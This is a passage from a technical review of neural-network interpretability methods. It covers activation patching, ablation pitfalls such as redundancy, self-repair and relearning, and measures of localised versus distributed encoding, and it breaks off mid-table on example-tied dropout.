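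Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer an explanation in *Whose Effect Is It?*, where they prove that if a state is split into orthogonal parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the answer in the opposite direction. In the toy network, patching the whole state raises the output by 4. The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ contributes +4, $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ contributes −4, and unit 3 contributes +4. A method that selects for large effects will choose a part with a positive contribution and leave out the part that opposes it.

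Their experiments support this. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, they patched the final state along a direction that DAS had learned for the sentiment of film reviews. The answer moved three times as far as it did when they replaced the whole input. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, training DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input instead of maximising the new answer. The same held across fourteen models. DAS also produced effects at places inside the networks where copying the whole state had no significant effect.

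Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing the effect of patching any learned direction with that of patching the whole state at the same place. By that standard, even the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has an inflated effect, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole state. The direction may still be real, but its score overstates what the network does with it. A difference of means or a probe avoids this source of inflation because the researcher fits it to activations without regard to the patch's effect.

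### Benchmarks

This affects how to read comparisons between methods. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a benchmark with four tasks and five models. One track tests how well methods find the components, and the connections between them, that a model needs for a task. Attribution patching did well there, as did methods that learn which components to keep. The other track tests how well methods find where a model represents a particular variable. DAS did best on that track, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons.

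DAS's lead could mean that models often represent variables along directions that mix units, as suggested earlier for agreement in DeepSeek. But the benchmark scores a representation by whether intervening on it changes the model's behaviour as expected, and DAS is trained on that kind of intervention. On an earlier benchmark, CausalGym, DAS's median score was two to three times that of patching the whole state, and Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute its lead to the inflated effect rather than to a better choice of location. The result for neurons is easier to trust, and it suggests that ranking ordinary units works nearly as well as ranking the features of a sparse autoencoder, at least on these tasks.

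*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition based on the benchmark. In the track on components, entrants submitted circuits of different sizes, and the organisers measured how much of the model's behaviour each one preserved. Combining the scores of several methods helped, as did discarding components whose contributions were unstable. In the track on variables, nonlinear methods improved the results substantially, although a more flexible method can also more easily produce the right answer by a route the model doesn't use. Both tracks measure success on the task under study, so off-target damage still needs a separate measurement.

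### Moving a computation into another prompt

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) applied four tests to attention heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral). The tasks were arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, and calculations with dates and times.

1. Necessity: does removing the head harm one kind of task more than the others?
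2. Decodability: can a linear probe read information about the task from the head's activation?
3. Reversal: after an ablation, does restoring the head's own activation repair the damage?
4. Transfer: if one copies the head's activation into a prompt that asks for a different computation, does the model perform the computation of the original prompt?

Quirke first set attention heads to zero at every token. In 13 of 18 combinations of model and task (the tasks included factual recall as a control), this yielded a set of up to five heads whose removal was clearly selective. Probes on the selected heads identified the kind of task with 76 to 93% accuracy.

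The clearest example is time arithmetic in Qwen. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, cutting its probability to about 15% of its former value. The largest drop in log-probability on any other kind of task was 0.486. The leading head was in the model's first layer. Restoring its activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, compared with only 6% over the answer.

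These results would normally be good evidence that the head determines which calculation the model does. Quirke then copied the head's activation from a prompt that asked for an addition of times into one that asked for a subtraction. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, so its probability more than tripled. But when the source prompt asked for the same computation as the target, the rise was larger, at 1.338. Related answers and irrelevant ones in the same format also became more likely. The patch had transferred something general about the prompt, which would have looked like a transfer of addition without the control.

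Quirke reports eight representative heads or sets of heads that were necessary, decodable and repairable over the prompt, but none passed the transfer test.

| Model and task | Heads | Damage repaired over the prompt | Change in log-probability of the source prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | One, layer 0 | 82% | +1.209, but more in the control |
| Llama, digits | One, layer 0 | 100% | +0.001 |
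| Llama, comparisons | One, layer 8 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparisons | One, layer 6 | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | One, layer 25 | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, dates | Top five | 98% | −0.006 |
| Mistral, comparisons | One, layer 8 | 95% | No more than in controls |
| Mistral, comparisons | Top five | 83% | No more than in controls |

Reversing the ablation adds little to the evidence that the heads are necessary. Restoring their activations at every token returns the model to its ordinary run, whatever the heads do, so the test can only show when the model depends on them. It also can't show how much of the original damage was spoofing.

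The failure to transfer is harder to interpret. The target prompt still contains an explicit instruction to subtract, and other heads still carry it. If switching the computation requires changing several heads together, as in the AND circuit, then copying one head will have no effect even if that head carries the operation. Quirke's positive controls are consistent with this. Adding a direction known to represent a task to Qwen's residual stream raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but never succeeded when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The successful injection of entity cells described earlier also used an open prompt, with the letter X in place of a name.

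To show that an override is possible, Quirke trained three copies of a tiny transformer to add and subtract. One developed a compact signal for the operation, and adding the appropriate direction to its residual stream raised the rate of switched answers from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The other two developed no such signal, so Quirke couldn't test the method on them.

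Quirke also tried to override an operation inside a longer calculation, such as $(a \pm b) \times c$. A probe could easily read from Qwen's residual stream whether the model had to add or subtract. But adding the corresponding direction produced the other operation's answer in none of 32 attempts either way, which puts the true rate below about 11% with 95% confidence. For this form, steering one of the two ways barely affected the output, so its failure is weaker evidence. Steering also never succeeded on a second form, $(a \pm b) + c$.

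The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computational task, with 25 prompts per task. The main comparison involved only attention heads. Quirke therefore does not claim that these models lack a portable signal for the operation. Such a signal might lie in MLP neurons, in the residual stream or in a larger group of heads.

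## Why a small effect or a large one can mislead

Removing a unit can do almost no harm even when the unit carries the target, and great harm even when the unit has no special connection with the target. Both misleading results have several possible causes, most of which a further experiment can detect.

### Other units carry the same information

The best-known case is the "sentiment neuron". In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a language model on more than 80 million Amazon reviews and found one unit that indicated, almost by itself, whether a review was positive or negative. The model was an LSTM, an older design that reads text piece by piece and updates a list of numbers, called its state, after each piece.

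Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained a linear classifier on the model's state at the end of each review. They then retrained it without the sentiment neuron, and with only that neuron. The table gives the accuracy on four collections of reviews.

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
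|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.9% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.5% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 91.5% |

The sentiment neuron was almost enough to classify sentiment on its own, yet removing it hardly affected the classifier's performance. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen units each, and most of them outperformed the sentiment neuron. Information about sentiment was therefore spread widely through the state.

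But this experiment tested what a classifier can extract from the language model's units, not what the model itself uses. The model had processed every review with the neuron intact, so other units could have received sentiment information from it. The classifier was also retrained after each deletion, which let it switch to other units. Testing whether the model relies on the neuron would require holding the neuron at a constant value while the model processes text and measuring the effect on the model's own predictions.

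*Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, a later study of several models, found that a single direction in activation space captures most of the sentiment in a text. A direction of this kind can involve many units, and some simple algebra shows why removing one of them would then do so little. Suppose the sentiment signal is $s\,u$, where $u$ is a vector of length 1 and $s$ is the strength of the sentiment. Setting unit $i$ to zero leaves a signal along $u$ of

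$$s\,(1 - u_i^2)$$

If 100 units share the direction equally, each $u_i$ is 0.1. Removing one unit leaves 99% of the signal, removing 50 leaves half, and removing the direction itself leaves none.

When units are redundant, removing them together does much more damage than the total from removing each one alone, as in the either-or circuit described earlier. The next test is therefore to remove larger and larger sets of units without restoring any, or to remove the direction.

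### Later layers offset the loss

An ablation can also have a small effect because the rest of the network responds to it. *The Hydra Effect* describes this self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. It compares two measures of a layer's importance on factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the most probable next token. The total effect is how much ablating the layer lowers that score when all later layers can respond.

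For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 led those in layer 20 to add much more to the answer. Several late MLP layers normally lower the score of the leading token, and after the ablation they lowered it less. Dropout, which rewards a network for coping with missing units, cannot explain this compensation because the model was trained without it.

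If later layers account for the gap between the two measures, the share of the damage they repair is

$$\text{share repaired} = 1 - \frac{\text{total effect}}{\text{direct effect}}$$

The share of an ablation's effect that later components compensate for varies widely. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) examined single attention heads on ordinary text and found self-repair in many later layers, but it was imperfect, noisy and different from head to head. They attributed part of it to a small set of MLP neurons that erase what earlier components wrote, and part to normalisation, which enlarges the remaining contributions when one is removed.

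Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, give figures for one well-studied case, the gift-naming task in GPT-2 small. Three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing the right name. Removing all three lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the three heads were removed again with the backups frozen at their normal outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57. Without the backups' response, the loss would have been 0.85 instead of 0.28, so the backups made up for about two-thirds of it.

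To find such backups without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues measure how much the effect of ablating a component grows once the main components are gone:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed after } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed alone})$$

Here $S$ is the set of main components and $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output. This score ranks a randomly chosen known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score that used only the intact model. Removing three other heads did similar damage but didn't reveal the backups, so the response depended on which heads were removed. The evidence is weaker beyond this circuit. Across twelve other cases, the rank correlation between the score and the measured repair averaged only 0.12. All these experiments concern attention heads, not MLP neurons.

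Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until something fails. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer a simpler explanation. Suppose a unit adds 4 to the right answer's score, and a later unit always subtracts half of whatever the first one adds, so the answer normally gains 2. Ablating the first unit removes both the 4 and the subtraction, so the score falls by only 2. Half of the damage seems to have been repaired, although the later unit has done nothing new. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit like the later one a counterweight.

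They tested this on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to say whether a statement was true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, the core, accounted for 53 to 57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the strength $\lambda$ of the core's signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (the signal of the opposite verdict), and measured what each later unit $r$ contributed. The results fitted a straight line:

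$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A backup that switches on only after a failure would have produced a flat line followed by a sudden rise. Of the 81 units and directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights, with a negative slope. Lines fitted to the results at three strengths also predicted the results at two others fairly well.

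This is good evidence that much of what looks like self-repair is already present in the normal run. But the study covers only one task, and the researchers chose later units whose output weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups kept about 80% of their growth when normalisation was held fixed.

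A large direct effect with a small total effect is the typical sign of self-repair. The researcher can then hold later components or the normalisation at their pre-ablation values, or ablate the suspected backups as well.

### The replacement value keeps the signal or exaggerates it

The scale that Ahmad and colleagues use for the core also shows what an ablation does to a particular input. If a unit's activation is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner with the opposite truth value, then replacing it with $v$ gives a signal strength of

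$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

Suppose the unit has activation 6 on a true statement and 4 on the false version. Replacing the activation with 5 gives $\lambda = 0$ for both, which removes the signal. Replacing it with zero gives $\lambda = -5$ for the true statement and $\lambda = +5$ for the false one. Both statements now carry a signal for "false" five times as strong as normal, which is wrong for the true statement and correct for the false one. The model might then fail on every true statement and do better on the false ones, and an average over both would look like moderate damage.

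Resampling can leave the signal untouched. If half of the statements are true and the replacement comes from a random statement, half of the draws will have the same truth value as the original. These draws remove almost nothing, so the average damage is only about half of what always substituting the opposite signal would cause.

Errors of this kind cause damage that varies widely with the replacement value or affects only one class of inputs. The researcher should report the damage to each class separately and try both the midpoint and the opposite value as replacements. She can also train a new probe on the replaced activations alone. If the probe can still detect the target, the ablation has not removed the information.

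### The network learns the target again

Unlike relearning, which changes the weights through further training, self-repair happens within one run while the weights stay fixed. The two are easy to confuse because an ability survives the loss of its units in both cases, but relearning is not evidence of how the original network worked.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested small language models fine-tuned to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked the neurons by how differently they responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of names found with the share of the model's answers that were right. In DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, F1 fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after ablation, then rose to 0.915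 after two passes through the training data.

Place names had been concentrated in the later layers, but after retraining they appeared more in earlier ones. The neurons that came to represent them had often responded to related things before, and they kept some of that earlier role. A researcher who repeated the ranking would therefore get a different list of units for the same ability.

The model may have recovered quickly because much of its original knowledge survived, or because it relearned the task with its remaining neurons from training data that contained the right answers. Training a model that had never been trained on names, after damaging it in the same way, would help separate these explanations. In the ablation test itself, researchers can avoid this ambiguity by measuring the damage before any further training.

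### The ablation damages everything

The same study shows how a large effect can mislead. Removing half of DistilBERT's neurons reduced F1 for place names by 95%, but it reduced F1 for names of all kinds by 96%. The loss was hardly specific to places, which is unsurprising when so many neurons are removed.

In a second model, DistilGPT2, removing the half of the neurons most associated with place names lowered F1 from 0.434 to 0.385, but removing a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. Lo and colleagues describe this as expected because random neurons are unlikely to capture concepts critical for the task. But in that case, removing random neurons should have done less harm. A better explanation is that the random sets included neurons the whole model relied on, and that the ranking happened to leave these in place.

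If unrelated abilities decline along with the target ability, or if ablating random sets of units does as much harm, that is a sign of general damage. The researcher can then ablate fewer units and compare the effect with that of the matched controls described earlier.

### One unit does several jobs

Sometimes ablating a unit damages only a few unrelated abilities. If removing it harms the recognition of birds and the naming of tools but nothing else, the unit probably serves both. Calling it a "bird unit" is then wrong, even though it does help the network recognize birds.

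Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, a study from April 2026, developed a way to take such a neuron apart. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the vectors for all the tokens in the vocabulary gives a list of scores, one for each token, which indicates what the neuron promotes. In a neuron with a single clear meaning, a few tokens tend to have extreme scores while the rest stay close to the average. Kurtosis measures how far a list has this shape:

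$$\text{Kurt}(z) = \frac{\text{mean of } (z_i - \mu)^4}{\sigma^4}$$

The method rotates the neuron's weight vector to find nearby directions with high kurtosis. After finding one, it hides the tokens that stood out and searches again. The researchers call the results vocabulary channels. If $v$ is a channel scaled to length 1, one can remove it from the neuron's weights $w$ and leave the rest:

$$w' = w - (w \cdot v)\,v$$

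For example, let $w$ be (3, 4), where the first coordinate promotes words for birds and the second promotes words for tools. Ablating the neuron removes both effects. Removing only the channel (1, 0) leaves (0, 4), which still promotes words for tools.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested this on 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They inserted a neuron's output weights into a prompt that made the model repeat whatever came before, and counted how often the model produced the 50 tokens most typical of a channel. Removing that channel cut their count by 87 to 90% on average. Removing a different channel of the same neuron raised it by 14 to 24%, with very large variation between cases.

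Part of this result follows from the method, because the 50 tokens come from the channel itself, and subtracting the channel directly lowers their scores. The tokens also came from inserting a weight vector into a prompt rather than from running the model on a task. In a second experiment, closer to ordinary use, the researchers split the weights through which a neuron reads the residual stream and assigned each of the neuron's strongest inputs to the channel that matched it best. Removing a channel brought the neuron's activation close to zero on the inputs assigned to that channel but barely changed its activation on other inputs. This is good evidence that a single neuron can respond to different things through separable parts of its weights.

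When ablating a unit harms two abilities, the natural next step is to remove one channel at a time and measure both. If removing the bird channel harms performance on birds but not on tools, the target is more localised than the unit that contains it.

### The unit gives access to the information

A unit can also be essential because the network needs it to reach information stored elsewhere. Suppose a unit in an early layer responds to "France", and the weights of a later layer turn that signal into "Paris". Ablating the early unit stops the model from naming the capital, but the later weights still link France with Paris. The entity cells in Qwen2.5 may work this way.

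If ablating a unit removes very different facts together, the unit may give access to those facts rather than store them. Ablating a unit that gives access to facts about France should affect answers about its capital, currency and president, whereas ablating a store for one of these facts should affect only that one. This isn't conclusive, because a single place could also store all the facts about France.

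A stronger test is to replace the unit's signal with the one that normally represents another country, such as Germany. If the model now answers "Berlin", the unit selects what the later layers retrieve, and it can't be what stores the link between Germany and Berlin. The researcher can then look for where that link is stored by leaving the early unit intact and ablating later layers one at a time.

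The straight lines of Ahmad and colleagues show how much of a unit's effect is passed on from the core. Sixteen of their units were relays, whose contribution rises with the core's signal. In a normal run, $\lambda$ is 1, so ablating a relay removes $\text{own}_r + \gamma_r$. If $\text{own}_r$ is 0.2 and $\gamma_r$ is 0.8, the total effect is 1.0, but 0.8 of it comes from the core. Setting the core to neutral first would reduce the relay's effect to 0.2. Some of the core's effect may likewise come from even earlier layers.

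### The unit changes only the scale of the output

Some neurons change a model's confidence without favouring any answer. Ahmad and colleagues mention "entropy neurons", which lower confidence. A neuron can do this by writing a large value into a direction of the residual stream that hardly affects the answers' scores. Normalisation then divides the whole residual stream by a larger number, so all the scores shrink together.

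Suppose three candidate answers have scores of 4, 2 and 0, and the first is right. The model converts scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to each one and dividing by the sum, which gives 87%, 12% and 2%. If an ablation halves the scores to 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The loss on the right answer rises by 0.26, and its lead over the runner-up falls from 2 to 1. The order of the answers doesn't change, however, so the smaller lead doesn't show that the unit carried half of the model's knowledge of the answer.

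The researcher can check for this by multiplying all the scores after the ablation by one constant, chosen to minimize the loss on separate inputs. In the example, multiplying by 2 undoes all the damage. Any damage that remains after this correction can't come from scale alone.

### The same function with different units

All these cases assume that the units in question have some fixed relation to what the network does. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show mathematically how loose this relation can be. They analyse networks with two layers of weights and no function between them, so that the output is $W_2 W_1 x$. For any matrix $Q$ that has an inverse,

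$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)\,x = W_2 W_1 x$$

The hidden activations change from $W_1 x$ to $Q W_1 x$, but every output stays the same.

For example, one network might have two hidden units, one for the evidence $b$ for a bird and one for the evidence $c$ for a cat. A second network has the units $b + c$ and $b - c$, and its output weights recover $b$ as half their sum and $c$ as half their difference. Both networks give the same output for every input. Setting the first unit to zero in the first network removes the bird score and leaves the cat score intact, but in the second network it halves the bird score for a bird and the cat score for a cat. Ablation would therefore show localised encoding in the first network and distributed encoding in the second. Both results would be correct, but they depend on how each network arranges its computation, which can't be inferred from its outputs alone.

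Two networks with the same hidden activations can produce different outputs if their output weights differ, but a similarity score based on those activations would be the same for both.

In ordinary networks, which set negative sums to zero, an arbitrary $Q$ would generally change the answers. Braun and colleagues list several changes that don't:

- **An unconnected unit.** Somebody adds a unit that responds perfectly to birds and sets its outgoing weights to zero. It would come top of the ranking, and removing it would do nothing.
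- **A duplicate.** Somebody copies a unit and halves the outgoing weights of both copies. Removing either one now does half as much to the next layer's input.
- **A change of scale.** Somebody multiplies a unit's incoming weights by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10. Its activation is ten times as large, but its effect is the same.

They also trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits, then adjusted its weights until its hidden activations, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants. The network's answers on the training images didn't change.

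Networks don't usually end up in such a state by themselves. For linear networks, Braun and colleagues prove that if random noise disturbs the weights, the expected loss is lowest when the hidden activations and output weights are as small as possible. The similarities between inputs in the hidden layer must then reflect the task. A network can do well on new data or tolerate noisy inputs without meeting this condition. Even when it is met, the hidden activations of a linear network can be rotated freely, so the result constrains the pattern across units but not the role of any single unit.

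### From symptom to next test

More than one of these causes may be at work in the same experiment, so a result can fit several rows of the table.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Removing units one by one does little, but removing them together does far more than the sum | Redundancy | Remove growing sets of units, or the target direction |
| A unit adds a lot to the answer directly, but ablating it barely changes the output | Self-repair | Freeze later components, fix the normalisation, or remove suspected backups too |
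| The damage depends heavily on the replacement value, or falls on one class only | The replacement keeps or exaggerates the signal | Use the midpoint and the opposite value, and train a probe on the replaced activations |
| The damage is large but fades with further training | Relearning | Measure before retraining, and compare with a model that has to learn the task afresh |
| Unrelated abilities fall as much as the target, or random units do as much harm | General damage | Remove fewer units and use matched controls |
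| The target and a few unrelated abilities fall, while the rest survive | A unit with several functions | Remove one channel of the unit at a time |
| Many kinds of facts about one subject disappear together | The unit gives access to a store elsewhere | Insert another subject's signal, then ablate later layers |
| The loss rises, but the order of the answers stays the same | A change of scale | Rescale all the scores by one constant and measure again |
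| A unit matches the target closely, but removing it does nothing, alone or with others | The network doesn't use the unit | Check its outgoing weights, and activate it where the target is absent |

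## Deciding between localised and distributed encoding

A researcher can measure how localised or distributed an encoding is by checking how few units account for most of the damage from ablation, how little removing them impairs the network's other abilities, and whether she would select the same units from new data.

### Concentration, specificity and stability

Let $d_i$ be the fall in the right answer's score when the researcher removes unit $i$ alone. One measure of concentration is the effective number of units:

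$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i d_i\right)^2}{\sum_i d_i^2}$$

The effective number of units is 1 if removing one unit causes all the damage, and 100 if removing each of 100 units causes equal damage. Another measure is the smallest number of units that together account for 80% of the total damage. The two can differ widely. If removing one unit lowers performance by 5 points and removing each of 50 others lowers it by 0.1, the effective number is 3.9, but it takes 31 units to reach 80%. Half of the total comes from one unit and half from the other 50, so a plot of all the damages in order of size is more informative than either number. Both measures also rely on removing units one at a time, so they miss units that can compensate for each other's removal.

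Concentration is weak evidence of localised encoding without specificity, the degree to which the same removal leaves everything else intact. Removing a few keystone neurons makes a language model collapse, but those neurons don't encode any one target.

To measure stability, the researcher selects units separately from two halves of her data and compares the sets $A$ and $B$ by their Jaccard similarity:

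$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two sets of ten units that share six have a Jaccard similarity of 6/14, or 0.43, which can make the overlap seem smaller than it is. Even a modest similarity is unlikely to arise by chance, because two random sets of ten from 100,000 units would share a unit only about once in a thousand tries.

### A cliff in a distributed code

The shape of a damage curve can't settle the question alone. Suppose 100 units each add 0.1 to the right answer's score, which is therefore 10, and the only rival answer has a score of 6. No unit matters more than any other, so the code is fully distributed over the 100 units. The researcher removes them in any order:

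| Units removed | Score of the right answer | Lead over the rival | Probability of the right answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 98% | Right |
| 20 | 8 | 2 | 88% | Right |
| 39 | 6.1 | 0.1 | 52% | Right |
| 41 | 5.9 | −0.1 | 48% | Wrong |
| 60 | 4 | −2 | 12% | Wrong |

Accuracy holds until 40 units are gone, when the two answers tie, and then collapses. The score falls by the same 0.1 at every step, so the last few units weren't critical, though accuracy alone could make them seem so.

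The same code can also produce a smooth decline in accuracy. If the researcher asks many questions and the rivals' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the model still answers a share $1 - k/100$ of the questions correctly after losing $k$ units, so accuracy falls in a straight line. The shape of an accuracy curve therefore depends both on how the model encodes the target and on how large its leads were before the ablation.

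A common measure of how concentrated a representation is counts the units a researcher has to remove before a prediction changes. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 after randomly changing 10% of the labels to a wrong class. The network could learn those labels only by memorising them. For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled photographs, they repeatedly removed the unit that mattered most to that photograph and least to a random batch of others. The prediction changed after an average of 5.1 removals for mislabelled photographs and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones.

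Maini and colleagues conclude that a small number of neurons is responsible for each memorised example. But when a photograph of a cat is labelled "truck", everything the network has learned about cats supports "cat", so the score for "truck" may be only slightly higher than the score for "cat". Fewer removals would then be needed to change the prediction, even if the memory were spread as widely as that of a correctly labelled photograph. Measuring how much each removal lowers the "truck" score would distinguish between the two explanations. The network's accuracy on the other training photographs was also about 10% higher after the removals for mislabelled examples than after those for correct ones, but this could be because the researchers had removed only a third as many units, rather than because the removals were more specific.

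### Units and directions

How concentrated a feature is also depends on the axes the researcher uses to measure it. Suppose two units carry two features, "bird" and "red". "Bird" at strength 3 adds (3, 3) to their activations, and "red" at strength 2 adds (2, −2), so a photograph of a red bird gives (5, 1). "Bird" is spread equally over both units, but it lies along a single direction, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, so it would occupy one coordinate if the researcher used that direction as an axis.

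Instead of removing units, she can project out the direction:

$$a' = a - \big(v \cdot (a - \bar{a})\big)\,v$$

Here $v$ has length 1 and $\bar{a}$ is the mean activation. The operation sets the amount of the target to its average and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged. In the example, with a mean of zero, the results are:

| Intervention | Activations | Strength of "bird" | Strength of "red" |
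|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| Set unit 1 to zero | (0, 1) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Set unit 2 to zero | (5, 0) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Set both to zero | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Project out the bird direction | (2, −2) | 0 | 2 |

Projecting out one direction removes "bird" without affecting "red", but no choice of units to ablate can do this. Ablating units would therefore suggest a distributed code and cause heavy off-target damage, even though the network represents the two features completely separately.

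It would be too easy to conclude that the code is localised after all. Any target that a linear probe can read has a direction, however many units contribute to it, so "it lies along one direction" is true of nearly everything researchers look for. The useful question is how many units share the direction. Since unit $i$ carries a share $v_i^2$ of the signal along $v$, the effective number of units becomes

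$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i v_i^4}$$

which is 2 in the example and 100 for a direction spread equally over 100 units.

Whether it makes sense to single out individual units depends on the layer. An MLP neuron applies its activation function to one number at a time, so rotating the axes would change what the network computes. In the residual stream, however, a researcher could rotate the axes, adjust every weight that reads from or writes to the stream, and get the same outputs, apart from some details of normalisation. Studies that rank coordinates of the residual stream, such as the search for agreement units, therefore measure concentration along axes that the network's design does little to favour. Comparing single units with random directions, as Zhou and colleagues did, is a way to check whether training has favoured those axes anyway.

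One direction may not be enough to remove a target. Millière and Buckner describe iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020. The researcher trains a probe, projects out its direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats. If the columns of $V$ are the directions found so far, at right angles to one another and each of length 1, the activations that remain are

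$$a' = a - VV^{\top}a$$

The number of rounds before a new probe does no better than guessing is a rough count of the directions that carry the target. The researcher then runs the rest of the network on $a'$, the activation with those directions removed, and measures how much performance drops. Ravfogel and colleagues used such directions to make the language model BERT treat a word as inside or outside a relative clause, and tested whether its verb agreement errors changed as linguistic theory predicts.

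The method removes only what a linear probe can find, so the network might still use a nonlinear encoding of the target. Each round also removes some of the other information encoded along the same direction. A matching control projects out the same number of random directions.

### Five checks on "hallucination neurons"

In 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that a very small set of neurons predicts and influences hallucination, a language model's production of false or unsupported statements. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-examined this claim in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They asked Gemma 3 4B each question ten times and kept only the questions it always got right or always got wrong. They trained an L1-penalised probe on the contributions of all 348,160 MLP neurons and selected every neuron with a non-zero weight.

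The probes needed very few neurons. On general trivia, nine neurons gave an AUROC of 0.811, which is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated case above a randomly chosen correct one. On biomedical questions, eight neurons gave 0.974. The researchers then applied five diagnostics, and the table gives the results for Gemma on three question sets, for which the probes selected 22 neurons in total.

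| Diagnostic | Warning sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with an unselected one | More than about 30% | 19 of 22 |
| Average Jaccard similarity between selections from five resampled training sets | Below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Share of selected neurons that also rank at the top with an L2 penalty | Below 50% | 0% to 25% |
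| Effect of suppression, compared with random neurons from the same layers | No fixed threshold | 2.4 points against 1.4 |
| Jaccard similarity between selections for different sets of questions | Zero or close to it | 0 to 0.29 |

The first three results suggest that the probe picked representatives from groups of similar neurons, as an L1 penalty tends to do. The case would be stronger if the study reported how many randomly chosen neurons have such close correlates, because if most do, 19 of 22 is unremarkable. The repeat selections were also more alike than their Jaccard values of 0.45 to 0.69 suggest. For sets of equal size, those values mean that 62 to 82% of the neurons reappeared.

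Suppression is the ablation test, and its result is weak. On trivia, setting the nine selected neurons to zero lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. With random neurons set to zero, accuracy was 48.2%, only one percentage point higher, or five questions out of 500. In MedGemma, a medical version of the model, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy on biomedical questions by 0.9 points, while suppressing random ones raised it by 1.8 points.

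Cavus and colleagues describe these effects as statistically significant and beyond the random baseline. But their significance test compares suppressing the selected neurons with leaving the model intact, not with suppressing random neurons. Without the spread of results across random sets of neurons, readers can't tell whether the one-point difference is real.

It is also odd that accuracy fell, since removing neurons that cause hallucinations should raise it. The selection method may be partly responsible, because it selects any neuron with a non-zero weight, including those that signal a correct answer. The scoring may also matter, because it counts a refusal as an error, so a model that became more cautious would appear less accurate. The researchers did not measure the effect on other abilities.

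Some neurons did recur. Neuron 4146 in layer 16, for example, appeared in Gemma's selections for both trivia and biomedical questions, and in MedGemma's selections. Cavus and colleagues suggest ablating it alone, but had not done so. Gemma's selections for biomedical and general web questions had no neurons in common, yet the probe for web questions scored 0.809 on the biomedical ones. The most likely explanation is that many neurons carry information about whether the answer will be wrong, and that a probe can work with almost any small set of them.

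### Networks in which the location is known

In all these cases nobody knows the right answer, so a test might fail because the method is flawed. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by deciding in advance where a network will store something.

Maini and colleagues did this with a method they call example-tied dropout. In each layer, one group of units is always active during training. Each training example also has a few units tied to it, which are active only when the network sees that example. The network can use the shared units for features that examples have in common and the tied units for what is specific to one example. As before, 10% of the training labels were wrong. After training, they switched off all the tied units.

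| Data | Wrong labels reproduced, before and after | Accuracy on correctly labelled training images, before and after | Accuracy on new images, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
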